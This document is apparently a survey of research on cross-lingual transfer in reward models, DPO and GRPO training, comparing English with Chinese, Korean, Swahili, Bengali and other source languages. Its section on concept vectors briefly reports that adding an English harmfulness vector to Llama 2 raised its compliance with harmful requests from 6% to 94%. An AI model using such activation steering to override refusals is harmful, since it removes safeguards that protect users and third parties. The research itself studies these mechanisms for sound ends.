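The researchers also tested whether the English reward model's advantage carried over to a model trained on its scores. They translated 10,000 prompts into each language and had Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct write four answers to each. Either the English or the target-language reward model scored the answers, and the highest- and lowest-scoring ones became a preference pair for DPO. For 805 translated prompts, GPT-4o then compared the trained model's answers with reference answers from GPT-4-Turbo.

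Training on labels from the English reward model raised the win rate in every language, by up to 9.3 percentage points in Spanish. The paper's introduction gives an average increase of 9.5%, which must be a relative figure if both numbers are right. Labels from the English reward model led to higher win rates than labels from the target-language reward model in Spanish, Italian and Korean, and to equal win rates in Chinese.

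This is the paper's best evidence that English training is useful in practice. Qwen wrote the answers directly in the target language, so the English reward model's success doesn't depend on judging translated answers. However, the models it was compared with were still trained on translations, and GPT-4o may have its own biases in each language.

### Translation noise

The English reward model learned from the original English pairs, and the other four learned from machine translations of those pairs with the same preference labels. If an answer lost because of a small mistake in its code or an awkward sentence, machine translation might fix that flaw or add a worse one to the winning answer. The Korean reward model would then learn from a pair with the wrong label. Yang and colleagues suspect a similar distortion when a system translates answers into English before scoring them.

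The reasoning scores in Hong and colleagues' appendix suggest that translation seriously damaged the test. The Chinese reward model on Llama got 86.6% of the reasoning pairs right in the original English, but only 53% to 62% in the four translations. The English reward model fell too, from 95.5% to between 72% and 79%. Hong and colleagues take English's lead in reasoning as support for their account, because the category is so varied that a model has to generalise well to succeed. But if Chinese training had destroyed the model's general ability to judge reasoning, it should have done badly in English as well, and most of its errors appear only when the pairs are translated.

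Wang and colleagues point out that the preferred answers to RewardBench's maths questions put the final result in a LaTeX box, while the rejected ones put it after "# Answer". A reward model can get these pairs right by favouring the boxed format, without assessing the maths. No one has checked how much of the English advantage comes from this, but reasoning accounts for more than half of the average lead.

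The translated test is hard even for much stronger models. GPT-4o scored 86.7% on the English version, 75.2% on the Korean and 72.1% on the Chinese. Part of that drop may come from GPT-4o being weaker in Korean and Chinese, but translation has probably also removed the difference that made one answer better in some pairs.

To separate the effect of translation noise from that of the language itself, researchers could translate the English pairs into Korean and back, then train on the result. If the reward model did as badly as the Korean one, noise would be the cause. Hong and colleagues didn't run this control. The nearest evidence comes from *MPO* (2025), a study of multilingual safety training that produced its preference data with three translation models of 600 million, 1.3 billion and 3.3 billion parameters. Results from the standard training methods varied considerably with translation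 quality. Wu and colleagues' English judgements likewise lost their clear lead over other sources once translated.

But noise doesn't always decide the outcome. Wu and Choudhury also used machine translation, turning English Reddit discussions into Korean, Thai and Chinese. Training on the translated preferences beat training on the English originals in eight of nine comparisons and tied in the ninth, with an average advantage of 3.9 points. In Hong and colleagues' 3B experiments, English led by almost exactly the same margin.

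Several differences between the two experiments could explain this. Wu and Choudhury trained and tested on the same Reddit forums and used the same translation system throughout, so their translated Korean training data shared the style and translation quirks of the test. Hong and colleagues tested on a benchmark unlike most of their training data, where familiarity with the training data's style helps less. Hong and colleagues' base models also probably knew more Korean and Chinese than Wu and Choudhury's Gemma-2b. English seems to do best when the reward model must generalise to new material, and worse when the target-language training data closely resemble the test.

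### Preferences from native speakers

A fairer test would use preferences originally expressed in the target language. *Cheems* (Wen, Lou and colleagues, 2025) built a Chinese benchmark from Chinese prompts and human rankings of Chinese answers, with no translation from English at the judging stage. It then trained reward models from Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct on each of thirteen existing preference datasets.

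| Training data | Accuracy on public prompts | Accuracy on users' instructions |
|---|---|---|
| UltraFeedback (English) | 76.8% | 74.8% |
| HH-RLHF (English) | 75.3% | 74.0% |
| Huozi (best existing Chinese set) | 72.8% | 68.2% |
| HH-RLHF-cn (Chinese) | 70.4% | 64.6% |
| New Chinese pairs, GPT-4o's verdicts | 77.8% | 74.3% |
| New Chinese pairs, human verdicts | 85.2% | 82.3% |

English data beat the existing Chinese data even on a Chinese test, so English's lead in Hong and colleagues' experiment is not only due to their translated benchmark. HH-RLHF did much better than HH-RLHF-cn, which, judging by its name, is a Chinese version of the same collection. However, the new Chinese pairs judged by humans beat every English dataset by at least seven points.

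The pairs with GPT-4o's verdicts, in the row above, help explain why. They also consist of Chinese prompts and answers, and there are almost nine times as many of them, yet they were only about as useful as UltraFeedback. Chinese text alone therefore gave no clear advantage over English text, and the gain came with the human judgements. Part of that gain must reflect the test, because Wen and colleagues used the same annotation procedure for the training data and the benchmark. The reward model trained on the human verdicts also scored 89.7% on the original English RewardBench, so what it learned from Chinese also applied to English.

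Wang and colleagues' non-English reward model, which beat their English one on RM-Bench, also learned from native data. Fluent speakers judged answers in conversations that users had started in languages other than English. The model lost to the English one by 4.3 points on JudgeBench, which tests whether a model can identify the correct answer to questions in knowledge, reasoning, maths and coding. Reward models trained to write a critique before giving a score showed the same pattern, but the gaps on both benchmarks shrank to 1 to 1.5 points. Hong and colleagues' translated data transferred to English far less well. On Llama, their four non-English reward models scored 9 to 11 points below the English one on the original RewardBench. But Wang and colleagues started from a 70B model, and a larger model may also be better at applying preferences learned in another language to English.

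Native preference data don't always work better than translations. In *CARE*, Guo, Naous and colleagues (2025) had native speakers rate answers to questions about Chinese, Arab and Japanese culture, then used the ratings to train four models of 7 to 9 billion parameters with DPO. On new questions of the same kind, these models beat models trained on translated UltraFeedback in seven of eight comparisons. The researchers also tested the Chinese part of Wang and colleagues' dataset, which is native but covers general topics. It did worse than translated UltraFeedback for three of the four models, and three scored lower after training on it than before. The advantage of the cultural data seems to depend on their subject as well as their origin. No model in this comparison was trained on untranslated English, so the experiment doesn't show whether English would have done better still.

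English-only training also did worse than broad multilingual training in a second comparison. *MR3* (Anugraha, Hung and colleagues, 2025) trained judge models that reason before giving a verdict, using data in 72 languages, and compared them with judges of the same sizes trained only on English. On MM-Eval, a benchmark in 18 languages, the multilingual judges scored 2.0 to 4.8 points higher. The English-only judges scored slightly below their own base models, although only the 8B model's drop was clearly larger than the variation between runs. Scores should not have dropped if English training simply preserved what a multilingual model already knew. However, the multilingual judges had at least seven times as many training examples, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of language choice.

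None of Hong and colleagues' five languages is low-resource, and machine-translating the same preference pairs would be a poor way to test one. Machine translation is usually worse for languages with little text, so a Swahili version of the 86,000 pairs would probably contain more errors than the Korean one. A reward model trained on the Swahili version might do badly even if judgements by Swahili speakers were excellent training data.

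## Training in eleven languages, including Swahili, Telugu and Bengali

Dobler and colleagues (August 2026) avoid translated answers by having models write their own, which a program then checks. Their experiment is the largest to use low-resource languages as sources, with separate training runs in eleven languages. However, the models are rewarded for solving maths or logic problems correctly, not for matching human preferences.

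### What a checked answer can stand in for

An arithmetic problem has the same answer in Bengali as in English, so a program can judge both equally well. This rules out two explanations that complicate the earlier experiments, differences between annotators and translation errors that reverse a verdict. If Bengali is still a worse source than English, the cause must be the prompts or how well the model handles Bengali.

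The reward also leaves out much of what a preference signal contains. People prefer answers that are clear, polite, safe and well written, and the program checks none of this, so a model can earn the full reward without writing good Bengali. The experiment can therefore test the general claim that training in a low-resource language does little for other languages, but it can't show that the judgements of Bengali speakers would transfer as well as those of English speakers. Dobler and colleagues note that they didn't study reward models or open-ended tasks.

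### How the training works

The method is group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), a form of reinforcement learning. The model writes several answers to one prompt, eight in this case, and each answer i gets a reward rᵢ. Training then makes an answer more or less likely according to its advantage, which is its reward minus the group's average:

Aᵢ = rᵢ − (r₁ + r₂ + … + r₈) / 8.

A correct answer scores 1 point, plus 0.5 for the right format and 0.5 for reasoning in the required language. A wrong answer scores 0. Suppose that, of eight answers, two score 2 points each, a third scores 1.5 because its reasoning is in the wrong language, and the other five are wrong. The average is 0.69, so the advantages (score minus average) are 1.31 for the first two, 0.81 for the third and −0.69 for the rest.

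If all eight answers are wrong, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from that prompt. This could easily happen in low-resource languages. Before training, the smallest model, Qwen3-1.7B-Base, solved 5.0% of the test problems in English and 0.1% in Swahili. Dobler and colleagues therefore started every type of problem at its easiest level and raised the difficulty only when the model got more than 70% of its recent answers right. As a result, the eleven runs did not use equally hard problems. A model that is weak in Swahili probably spent longer on easy ones, which could make Swahili look like a worse source than it is.

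The experiments used nine base models with 1 to 8 billion parameters, from the Qwen, Gemma and SmolLM families. The three Qwen3-Base models had only been pretrained, while the other six had already had further training. Each run used prompts in one language: English, Chinese, German, French, Spanish, Russian, Japanese, Thai, Swahili, Telugu or Bengali. It lasted 500 steps, with 64 prompts per step and eight answers per prompt, for a total of 256,000 answers. An additional run mixed all eleven languages.

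The training problems came from 62 templates, including equations, mazes and small sudokus. The tests covered new problems from the same templates, 30 other types of problem and two maths benchmarks. They also covered Italian, Korean and Portuguese, which no training run had used. The researchers ran each setting only once, so small differences may be due to chance.

### Bengali does as well as English

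The table shows the average gain across all nine models on new problems of the familiar types, in percentage points over the untrained model. It covers the eight training languages other than English, Bengali and Swahili, so that these three source languages are compared on the same target languages.

| Trained in ↓ / tested in → | Chinese | German | French | Spanish | Russian | Japanese | Thai | Telugu | Average |
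|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 20.5 | 22.9 | 21.8 | 22.7 | 21.1 | 21.5 | 22.6 | 18.9 | 21.5 |
| Bengali | 21.5 | 22.4 | 21.8 | 21.9 | 22.3 | 23.3 | 23.4 | 23.1 | 22.5 |
| Swahili | 18.3 | 19.7 | 19.3 | 19.6 | 18.0 | 18.6 | 20.6 | 18.7 | 19.1 |

Training in Bengali gives an average score one point higher than training in English. More than half of that lead comes from results on Telugu, another Indian language. Without Telugu, the averages are 22.4 for Bengali and 21.9 for English. Training in Telugu works almost as well as training in English, with an average of 21.5 on the remaining seven languages. Swahili is clearly the weakest source, but training in it still gives almost nine tenths of the benefit of training in English.

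None of the runs trained on Korean, so it allows a comparison of all eleven source languages. Russian and Japanese training each improved Korean by 26.3 points, the most of any source, followed by Telugu at 26.0 and Bengali at 25.8. English ranked tenth at 23.5, ahead of only Swahili at 20.4. For Italian, Spanish and French helped most, and English ranked seventh. These rankings suggest that English has no general advantage as a source.

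The models that improved most have the largest effect on these averages, and the relative benefit of each training language varies by model. On SmolLM3-3B, Swahili training raised scores in the eight languages of the table by 26.4 points, nearly as much as English training (27.2). On Qwen3-4B, which had already been through post-training, Swahili training raised scores by 2.8 points, about a third of the gain from English (8.2), while Bengali training raised them by 9.4.

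Among the three low-resource sources, languages with more text on the web transfer better, with Bengali first and Swahili last. That may be because the models know Swahili least well, but the pattern doesn't hold across all the languages. Thai has a far smaller web share than German or Spanish, yet it is one of the best sources in the experiment.

### Swahili gains most from Swahili

Training in Swahili raised Swahili scores by 32.2 points, the largest gain in the matrix. Telugu, the next-best source, raised them by 20.5 points, and English by only 17.3. Swahili speakers therefore get at least 11.7 points less improvement if the model is trained in another language. French speakers lose little from training in Spanish, which raised French scores by 24.6 points, compared with 25.6 for training in French.

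Swahili, Telugu and Bengali start from lower scores and have more room to improve, which helps explain why they look like the best languages to train in when judged by the same-language runs alone. Before training, the nine models solved an average of 17% of the problems in Swahili and 35% in English. After training in the language of the test, they solved about 49% in Swahili and 60% in English, so Swahili still finished lower despite its larger gain.

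Mixing the languages didn't solve this. Training on all eleven languages raised Swahili scores by 20.7 points, hardly more than training on Telugu alone, even though about one prompt in eleven was in Swahili.

### English as the language of reasoning

Bengali's success depends partly on English, which still served as a pivot in these runs. In all the results so far, the reward favoured reasoning in English whatever the language of the prompt, so the model typically worked through Bengali problems in English before answering.

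Dobler and colleagues also trained versions with a reward for reasoning in the language of the prompt. They did this only for languages the model already used in at least 2.5% of its reasoning, because training cannot reward something that never occurs. The next table compares versions with and without this reward for two Qwen models, with gains averaged over all 14 test languages.

| Prompts and rewarded reasoning | Qwen3-1.7B-Base | Qwen3-4B-Base |
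|---|---|---|
| English prompts, English reasoning | 32.6 | 43.2 |
| Bengali prompts, English reasoning | 34.6 | 46.2 |
| Bengali prompts, Bengali reasoning | 29.8 | 39.1 |

Bengali prompts did better than English prompts when the model reasoned in English, but worse when it had to reason in Bengali. The averages include Bengali itself, which slightly inflates the Bengali runs' scores and makes their drop below English more telling.

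Part of the drop comes from a mismatch at test time between the language of the prompt and the language the model reasons in. When prompted in a language they had not trained in, models rewarded for native reasoning used their training language 51% of the time, the prompt's language 35% of the time and English 9% of the time. A model trained on Bengali might therefore work through a Japanese problem in Bengali. This mismatch can't arise in languages the model had trained in, but English reasoning was still better there by 1.3 to 4.1 points, depending on the model. The advantage was larger for Bengali, Telugu and Swahili than for French, Chinese, Japanese or German.

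The gap is smaller than in previous research, which found losses of more than ten points when models had to reason in the user's language. The models in those studies had little or no training in that language, so such training seems to recover much of the loss. The small drop in accuracy may be worth accepting for a user who wants to read the reasoning in French, but the drop is larger in Swahili.

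For preference training, the lesson is that the language of the prompts and the language in which the model works can have separate effects.

### New tasks and lost skills

On the 30 types of problem that were new to the models, training in English and training in Bengali again helped about equally. Over the same eight languages, English training added 8.7 points, Bengali 8.6 and Swahili 7.2. Thai training beat English training in 13 of the 14 test languages, every one except English. Training in the test language was no longer reliably best, so the special benefit of Swahili data for Swahili applies mainly to the kinds of problem in the training data.

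Results differ sharply between models, which the averages don't show. The table below combines the new problem types with the two maths benchmarks, giving equal weight to the new types, easy maths and hard maths. Each figure is an average over the eleven training languages, including the source language, for models rewarded for reasoning in English.

| Base model | English | German | Bengali | Swahili |
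|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B-Base | +21.2 | +22.5 | +21.7 | +21.6 |
| Qwen3-4B-Base | +29.8 | +30.2 | +30.1 | +29.4 |
| Qwen3-8B-Base | +28.0 | +28.7 | +28.5 | +29.5 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | +3.1 | −0.4 | −3.8 | −2.8 |
| Qwen3-4B | +0.4 | −5.0 | −5.5 | −7.3 |
| Qwen3-8B | +0.5 | −2.3 | −5.2 | −7.3 |
| gemma-3-1b-it | +7.1 | +3.5 | +0.2 | +4.1 |
| gemma-3-4b-it | +5.4 | +4.9 | +5.8 | +6.1 |
| SmolLM3-3B | +10.1 | +10.0 | +10.2 | +8.6 |

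The source language hardly matters for the three models that had only been pretrained, and Swahili is even the best of the four sources for the largest of them. English is the only source in the table that doesn't harm the post-trained Qwen3 models. The Bengali and German figures for gemma-3-1b-it are probably low for a different reason. The model kept reasoning in those languages despite the reward for English.

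Much of the damage to the Qwen3 models is in hard maths. Averaged over 18 test languages, Qwen3-4B lost 25.5 points on these problems after Swahili training, 27.9 after Russian and 22.6 after German, but only 4.2 after English. The divide on this model is between English and every other training language, and has little to do with resource level. Resource level fits the Qwen3-8B results somewhat better. That model lost 8.6 points after Spanish training and 12.7 after German, compared with 25.7 after Swahili and 28.5 after Telugu, although it lost only 10.4 after Thai.

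Training in Swahili or Telugu caused a second kind of damage. Some of the new problems, such as anagrams and ciphers, contain English words. With English prompts, Qwen3-4B solved 65% of these before training and 46% after training in Swahili. Training in Telugu lowered its score by 13.6 points. With Swahili prompts, the Swahili-trained model improved by 6.6 points, so testing only in Swahili would not have revealed the problem. Dobler and colleagues saw no such collapse after training in the other nine languages.

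They also trained without the usual penalty for moving away from the starting model. They suggest that this penalty could have limited the damage, but perhaps also the gains. DPO includes such a penalty through β, so preference training in Swahili might do less harm than these runs did, though this is a guess.

The large gains of the Qwen3-Base models should also be interpreted with caution. On easy maths, Qwen3-4B-Base started at about 17% and improved by 61.0 points in the language of training and 59.9 in the others. The post-trained version already solved 84% of these problems and improved by about one point. The Base model had probably acquired most of the necessary maths in pretraining, and the new training taught it to reason before answering and to present the result properly. These habits are useful in any language, which would explain why the language of training made so little difference.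 The ability to judge which Bengali answer is more polite or better written may not transfer as easily.

Preference training usually starts from a model that can already follow instructions, so the post-trained models are the closer comparison in that respect. The choice of source language also matters most for these models.

### An earlier study with three languages

*Beyond English-Centric Training* (2025), by Shulin Huang and colleagues, had already found that training on non-English data gave better results than training on English, also using GRPO on reasoning problems. It trained two base models using only English, Chinese and German, so it shows that English isn't always the best source language but doesn't test any low-resource languages as sources.

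This result also held in the larger experiment. On new problems of familiar types, training in Chinese or German each improved performance in third languages by about one point more than training in English did. The pattern also appeared before reinforcement learning was used for reasoning. In *Revisiting the Primacy of English in Zero-shot Cross-lingual Transfer*, a model trained on machine-translated German classified sentence pairs slightly better on average across languages than one trained on the English originals, although it did worse on Swahili.

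The two GRPO studies differ more on the effect of the reasoning language. Huang and colleagues found losses of up to ten points when they rewarded reasoning in Chinese or German, several times the average gap in the larger experiment. Their prompts also forced the model to reason in the required language, which may explain some of the difference.

*Beyond English-Centric Training* also compared GRPO with supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model to imitate given answers. GRPO was more accurate and generalised better across languages. One possible explanation in the paper is that a model in reinforcement learning tries out its own answers and learns from the successful ones. DPO, a preference-training method, often uses a fixed set of answers that another model wrote. If a model carries Bengali training over to Japanese because it learns from its own attempts, DPO on ready-made Bengali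 pairs could transfer less well than GRPO.

### Preference training with low-resource languages

The direct test would be to train a reward model, or a model with DPO, on preferences in a low-resource language alone and measure the effect on other languages. A brief search found no such experiment. Two studies come close, but both mix the low-resource language with English.

*Language Chain in Alignment* (2026) takes 3,000 preference pairs from the English UltraFeedback dataset and uses GPT-5 to translate them into Chinese, Indonesian, Korean, Swahili and Bengali. One of its comparison methods is ordinary DPO, which trains the model on pairs in the language of the prompt. But the Swahili pairs share training batches with English pairs, so if the model improves in a third language, the English pairs could be responsible. The preference labels also come from the English dataset, not from Swahili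 speakers.

*Cross-Lingual Optimization for Language Transfer in Large Language Models* (2025) covers Swahili and Yoruba, along with four languages that have more text. It starts with 6,400 English instructions and answers from OpenAssistant and adds a machine translation of each, so half of the 12,800 examples are in English. Its preference pairs are unusual in that the preferred answer to a Swahili prompt is in Swahili and the rejected answer is in English. These pairs mainly teach the model to reply in the user's language, and they contain little information about which of two Swahili answers is better.

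To find out whether Swahili preferences transfer well to other languages, researchers would need Swahili speakers to compare answers written in Swahili, and English speakers to compare similar answers in English. They could then train one model on each set of comparisons and test both models in languages that neither set includes, as the GRPO experiment did with Korean.

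## How the pretraining mix changes the direction of transfer

Most of the experiments so far keep the base model fixed and change the language of the training data, and they show no simple link between pretraining coverage and transfer. A language's share of mT5's pretraining text did not predict how useful that language was as a source for summarisation, and Bengali was as good a source as English for reasoning problems. Another way to test the role of coverage is to compare base models pretrained on the same languages in different proportions.

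### Turning a value into a direction

*Exploring Multilingual Concepts of Human Values in Large Language Models* (Xu, Dong and colleagues, 2024) compared three model families. About 90% of Llama 2's pretraining text is English, and no other language in the study exceeds 0.16%. BLOOMZ has a more balanced mix, with 30% English, 16% Chinese and 13% French. Qwen's developers mention only English and Chinese, but Xu and colleagues guessed from the model's performance that it had also seen ten of the study's other languages.

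The researchers looked for seven values inside each model, including fairness, truthfulness and harmfulness. For each value they took pairs of English texts, such as a harmless request and a harmful one, and used Google Translate to put them into 15 other languages. In each layer, the researchers kept the model's vector for the last token, r⁺ for the positive text and r⁻ for the negative one, and averaged the differences over N pairs:

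v = (1/N) · Σ (rᵢ⁺ − rᵢ⁻).

The result, v, is the concept vector for that value in that language. They tested it on new pairs by checking whether v · r⁺ was greater than v · r⁻. Suppose v = (1.5, −1), and a new pair has r⁺ = (2, 1) and r⁻ = (1, 0.5). The dot products are 2 and 1, so v ranks the pair correctly.

A concept vector is therefore a very simple reward model. It gives each text a score, and its accuracy is the share of pairs it ranks correctly. However, each pair contrasts a text that fits a value with one that violates it, and these are often easier to tell apart than two decent answers to the same prompt.

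For transfer, the researchers applied the concept vector from a source language s to pairs in a target language t, and subtracted the accuracy of the target's own vector:

transfer(s→t) = Acc(s→t) − Acc(t).

If the Indonesian vector ranks 80% of Indonesian pairs correctly and the English vector ranks 83% of them correctly, transfer from English to Indonesian is +3 points. Transfer counts as successful if the average of these differences over the seven values is zero or more.

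### English gives in one model and receives in another

In the 7-billion-parameter versions of Llama 2 and Qwen, transfer ran mainly from the dominant languages to the others. In BLOOMZ, it ran in both directions, except that the languages with the least pretraining text still mostly received transfer rather than providing it. These languages were Tamil, Telugu, Swahili and Chichewa, which each made up between 0.00007% and 0.49% of the text.

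The table covers the eight languages that both Llama 2 and BLOOMZ were pretrained on. For each target language, it shows how many of the other seven languages had concept vectors that did at least as well as the target's own.

| Target language | Share of Llama 2's text | Llama 2, 7B | Qwen, 7B | Share of BLOOMZ's text | BLOOMZ, 560M | BLOOMZ, 7.1B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 89.70% | 0 | 1 | 30.04% | 1 | 7 |
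| Chinese | 0.13% | 1 | 1 | 16.17% | 1 | 1 |
| French | 0.16% | 2 | 4 | 12.90% | 7 | 7 |
| Spanish | 0.13% | 2 | 0 | 10.85% | 0 | 5 |
| Portuguese | 0.09% | 1 | 5 | 4.91% | 4 | 4 |
| Vietnamese | 0.08% | 1 | 3 | 2.71% | 6 | 7 |
| Indonesian | 0.03% | 6 | 5 | 1.24% | 7 | 6 |
| Catalan | 0.04% | 4 | 5 | 1.10% | 1 | 3 |

In Llama 2, including the 13B and 70B versions, vectors from other languages did not help in English. In the largest BLOOMZ model, vectors from all seven other languages helped in English, but English vectors rarely worked well in other languages. English had the largest share of the pretraining data in both models, so having the largest share does not by itself make a language a good source.

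The pretraining mix cannot be the whole explanation, as the BLOOMZ columns also show. The smallest and largest BLOOMZ models share the same mix, yet only one language helped English in the smallest model, while seven did in the largest. Hong and colleagues found a related change: the English lead among reward models disappeared when they moved from 3B to 7B base models. The model families also differ in their tokenisers, amount of training text and later training, so comparing Llama 2 with BLOOMZ is not a controlled test of the mix.

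### Accuracy as a confounder

The transfer measure subtracts the target language's own score, which favours transfer into weak languages. English vectors are already accurate on English pairs, so a vector from another language has little room to do better. A weak language's own score is low and easy to beat. Some of the measured transfer from strong to weak languages could therefore come from the subtraction.

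Xu and colleagues checked this by sorting all language pairs by whether the source or the target had the more accurate concept vector. When the source was at least as accurate, transfer succeeded in 55% of cases in Llama 2, 61% in Qwen and 68% in BLOOMZ. When the source was less accurate, transfer succeeded in 6%, 15% and 33% of cases, respectively. They conclude that accuracy is not the only factor, since transfer from accurate sources often fails and transfer from less accurate ones sometimes succeeds.

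That is right, but the gap between 55% and 6% shows that accuracy matters a great deal. Accuracy probably also explains part of the contrast between the models, because BLOOMZ's accuracy differs less between English and the other languages. It can't explain the result for English in the largest BLOOMZ model, where English had the highest accuracy of any language and still gained from all the others.

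Accuracy may also be how pretraining affects transfer. If a model was trained on little Indonesian text, its Indonesian concept vector will be imprecise and will also work poorly in other languages. In that case, controlling for accuracy would also remove part of the effect of pretraining.

Xu and colleagues also added the English harmfulness vector to Llama 2's internal vectors while the model answered harmful requests in eleven other languages. This raised the 7B model's average compliance rate from 6% to 94%, compared with 97% when they used each language's own vector. An English vector can thus control behaviour in other languages almost as well as a native one, but they didn't test transfer from any other language, so this doesn't show that English transfers better than French or Chinese.

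### English, Chinese and French as pivots for Swahili

He, Park and colleagues (2026) compare pivots more directly in *Soft Token Alignment for Cross-Lingual Reasoning*. They trained Qwen3-4B on 1,000 problems with worked solutions in ten languages and added a second objective that pulls the model's solution in each language towards its solution in a pivot language.

The method compares what the model is about to write, before it settles on a particular word. At each position, the model assigns a probability p(v) to every token v in its vocabulary. The researchers took the 30 most likely tokens, rescaled their probabilities to add up to one, and averaged their embeddings E(v) with those weights:

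e = Σ p(v) · E(v).

They call this average a soft token. If the model is torn between an English word and its Swahili equivalent, the soft token lies between the two. Averaging the soft tokens over a whole solution gives one summary vector, s. The training loss for a Swahili solution is then

L = L_text + λ · (1 − cos(s_pivot, s_Swahili)),

where L_text is the usual loss for predicting the solution's text and λ is 0.5. The pivot's vector stays fixed during this comparison, so Swahili moves towards the pivot and not the other way round.

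The next table shows accuracy on MGSM, a test of 250 school maths problems in each language.

| Qwen3-4B | Swahili | Average of seven languages |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 29.04% | 74.01% |
| Ordinary fine-tuning, no pivot | 47.20% | 76.25% |
| With English as pivot | 53.48% | 78.27% |
| With Chinese as pivot | 40.56% | 74.50% |
| With French as pivot | 36.80% | 72.87% |

Using English as the pivot improved on ordinary fine-tuning, but using Chinese or French was worse than using no pivot. Chinese and French are both high-resource languages, so a high resource level is not enough to make a good pivot. He et al. suggest that a pivot language works only as well as the model represents it. The model's scores before training fit this explanation, at 93% in English, 86% in Chinese and 81% in French.

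Three pivots are too few to establish the rule. The same model scored 83% in Thai, slightly more than in French, so a Thai pivot would have helped test whether the model's ability in a language matters more than the language's resource level. The Chinese and French solutions were also machine-translated from English. The researchers kept λ at 0.5 for every pivot, although the strength of the pull matters. Even with English as the pivot, average accuracy fell to 69.25% when they set λ to 1. A weaker pull towards Chinese might have done less damage.

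English also failed when the researchers used it more directly, pairing each question with the English solution so that the model learned to answer Swahili questions with English reasoning. Swahili accuracy fell to 26.24%, below its level before any training. In this experiment, English solutions were useful as a reference point for Swahili solutions but did not work as a replacement for them.

### Which languages help each other during pretraining

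So far the evidence concerns finished models. Longpre, Kudugunta and colleagues (2025), in *ATLAS*, measured transfer in pretraining itself. They trained a model on one language for 42 billion tokens and recorded its loss, which measures how badly it predicts the next token. They then trained a second model on an equal mix of that language and a partner, and counted how many tokens it needed to reach the same loss in the target language. With D for that number, the transfer score is

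score = −(D − 2 × 42 billion) / 42 billion.

If the bilingual model needs 84 billion tokens, 42 billion of them are in the target language, the same as for the first model. The partner language has made no difference, so the score is 0. If the bilingual model needs only 63 billion tokens, the score is 0.5, and if it needs 105 billion, the score is −0.5.

The study measured transfer scores directly for 80 language pairs and estimated the remaining pairs among 38 languages from other training data. In a subset of 30 languages, English was among the five best partners for 19 targets, French for 16, Spanish for 13 and Hebrew for 11. English is therefore the most widely useful partner, though it is outside the top five for about a third of the languages. Hebrew's rank is surprising because it has much less text than English or French. Urdu and Pashto had clearly negative scores with every other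 language.

This supports part of the premise about high-resource languages. The two languages in each pair get equal shares of the mix, so a larger share can't explain English's success. English may still benefit from more varied text. For a language with little text, filling half of a long training run means repeating the same documents many times, and the model learns less from each repetition. That could explain some of the poor results for Urdu and Pashto.

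The scores depend strongly on script. Pairs with the same script averaged −0.23 and pairs with different scripts −0.39, so adding a partner language slows learning on average, but less if the two share a script. Belonging to the same language family also helped. Across all pairs, the benefit from A to B was almost unrelated to the benefit from B to A (correlation −0.11). A language that benefits a lot from English may benefit English little, an asymmetry like the one Xu and colleagues found in Llama 2.

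Longpre and colleagues also calculated the cost of covering more languages. For K languages with equal shares, a model with N parameters and D tokens per language has the loss

L = L∞ + A · K^φ / N^α + B · K^ψ / D^β,

where L∞ is the loss that no amount of training can remove, and A, B, α and β are constants fitted to the data. They found φ = 0.11, which means that additional languages compete for the model's capacity, and ψ = −0.04, which means that each language needs slightly less text of its own because it learns from the others. Covering four times as many languages without losing quality takes a model 1.4 times as large and 2.74 times as much text in total. A small model with a balanced mix may simply lack the room to learn every language well, which could be one reason why the smallest and largest BLOOMZ models behave so differently.

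### Grammar follows similarity more than frequency

A study of grammar gives less support to the idea that languages with more text are better sources. In *Causal Interventions Reveal Typologically Organized Syntactic Mechanisms in Multilingual Language Models*, Boguraev, Nakai and colleagues (2026) looked for the part of a model's internal vectors that controls a grammatical choice, such as "is" or "are" after "the men near the cabinet". They found one direction that carries the distinction between singular and plural in one language. They replaced a sentence's value along that direction with the value from its singular or plural counterpart and checked whether the model switched to the other verb. If replacing the value along the same direction also changed the verb in another language, the two languages shared the mechanism.

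Mechanisms carried over between languages, more so when the languages had similar grammar. To test the role of frequency, the researchers used mGPT, a model trained on 61 languages, and estimated the amount of training text in each language from the number of documents in a public web collection. The correlation between this number and how well a language's mechanisms worked in other languages was 0.18 for number agreement, 0.36 for questions such as "what she saw" and 0.63 for the gender of pronouns. Languages whose mechanisms transferred well to others also tended to receive a lot of transfer, and were typically the most similar to the rest of the group.

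These correlations come from only 7 to 13 languages, and Boguraev and colleagues call them suggestive. To be significant at the usual 5% level, a correlation must reach about 0.75 with seven languages and about 0.55 with thirteen. The study could therefore easily miss a moderate effect of frequency, and the correlation of 0.63 for pronouns may be a sign of one. The study also doesn't include languages like Swahili or Telugu, so it can't show what happens when a model has seen very little of a language.

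Language similarity helped transfer here and in *ATLAS*, but it did not predict transfer for Wu and colleagues or for Philippy and colleagues, possibly because the experiments transfer different things. Word order and spelling matter directly when a model predicts text or chooses a verb form. They should matter less when it judges whether a summary is accurate, if it is competent in both languages.

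### A shared space in the middle layers

A common account of how a preference learned in one language can apply to another divides the model's layers into three stages. The first layers process the input tokens, the middle layers represent meaning in a form that depends less on the language, and the last layers turn that representation into words of the output language. If an English answer and its Swahili translation have similar vectors in the middle layers, a preference learned from one should apply to the other. If the model processes Swahili poorly, the vectors differ and the preference may not transfer.

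Several measurements fit this account. Xu and colleagues found that concept vectors from different languages were most alike in the middle layers. When He and colleagues gave Qwen3-8B the same 50 maths problems in seven languages, the cosine similarity between the versions was 0.82 in the first layer, 0.97 in the middle and 0.23 in the last.

High cosine similarity can be misleading, because all the vectors in a layer may point in roughly the same direction whatever the text is about. *Middle-Layer Representation Alignment for Cross-Lingual Transfer in Fine-Tuned LLMs* (Liu and Niehues, 2025) used a stricter test, checking whether a sentence's vector was closer to its translation than to hundreds of other sentences in the second language. Across 35 languages, Llama 3 and Qwen2.5 were most accurate in their middle layers, but even there average accuracy was below 50%. Accuracy for low-resource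 languages was less than half the average. Languages therefore do share a space, but only partly, and those with the least text are the least likely to be in it.

Liu and Niehues then trained the models on examples in five high-resource languages to pick out details such as dates and places from spoken commands. Performance in other languages was better where the middle layers had matched translations more accurately. Training on this task, whether in English alone or in all five languages, barely changed the matching. Hong and colleagues had argued that the choice of training language disturbs a model's representations. Liu and Niehues's result doesn't directly contradict this, because they used small add-on modules that adjust the model only slightly.

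To strengthen the shared space, they alternated training on the task with training that makes the middle-layer vectors of a sentence and its translation more similar and pushes them away from those of unrelated sentences. They repeated the experiment with different groups of languages, each time aligning the group with English. The table shows Llama 3's gains in F1 (a combined measure of missed and wrongly identified details, on a scale of 0 to 100). The last column, derived from their averages, covers languages that had neither task examples nor alignment.

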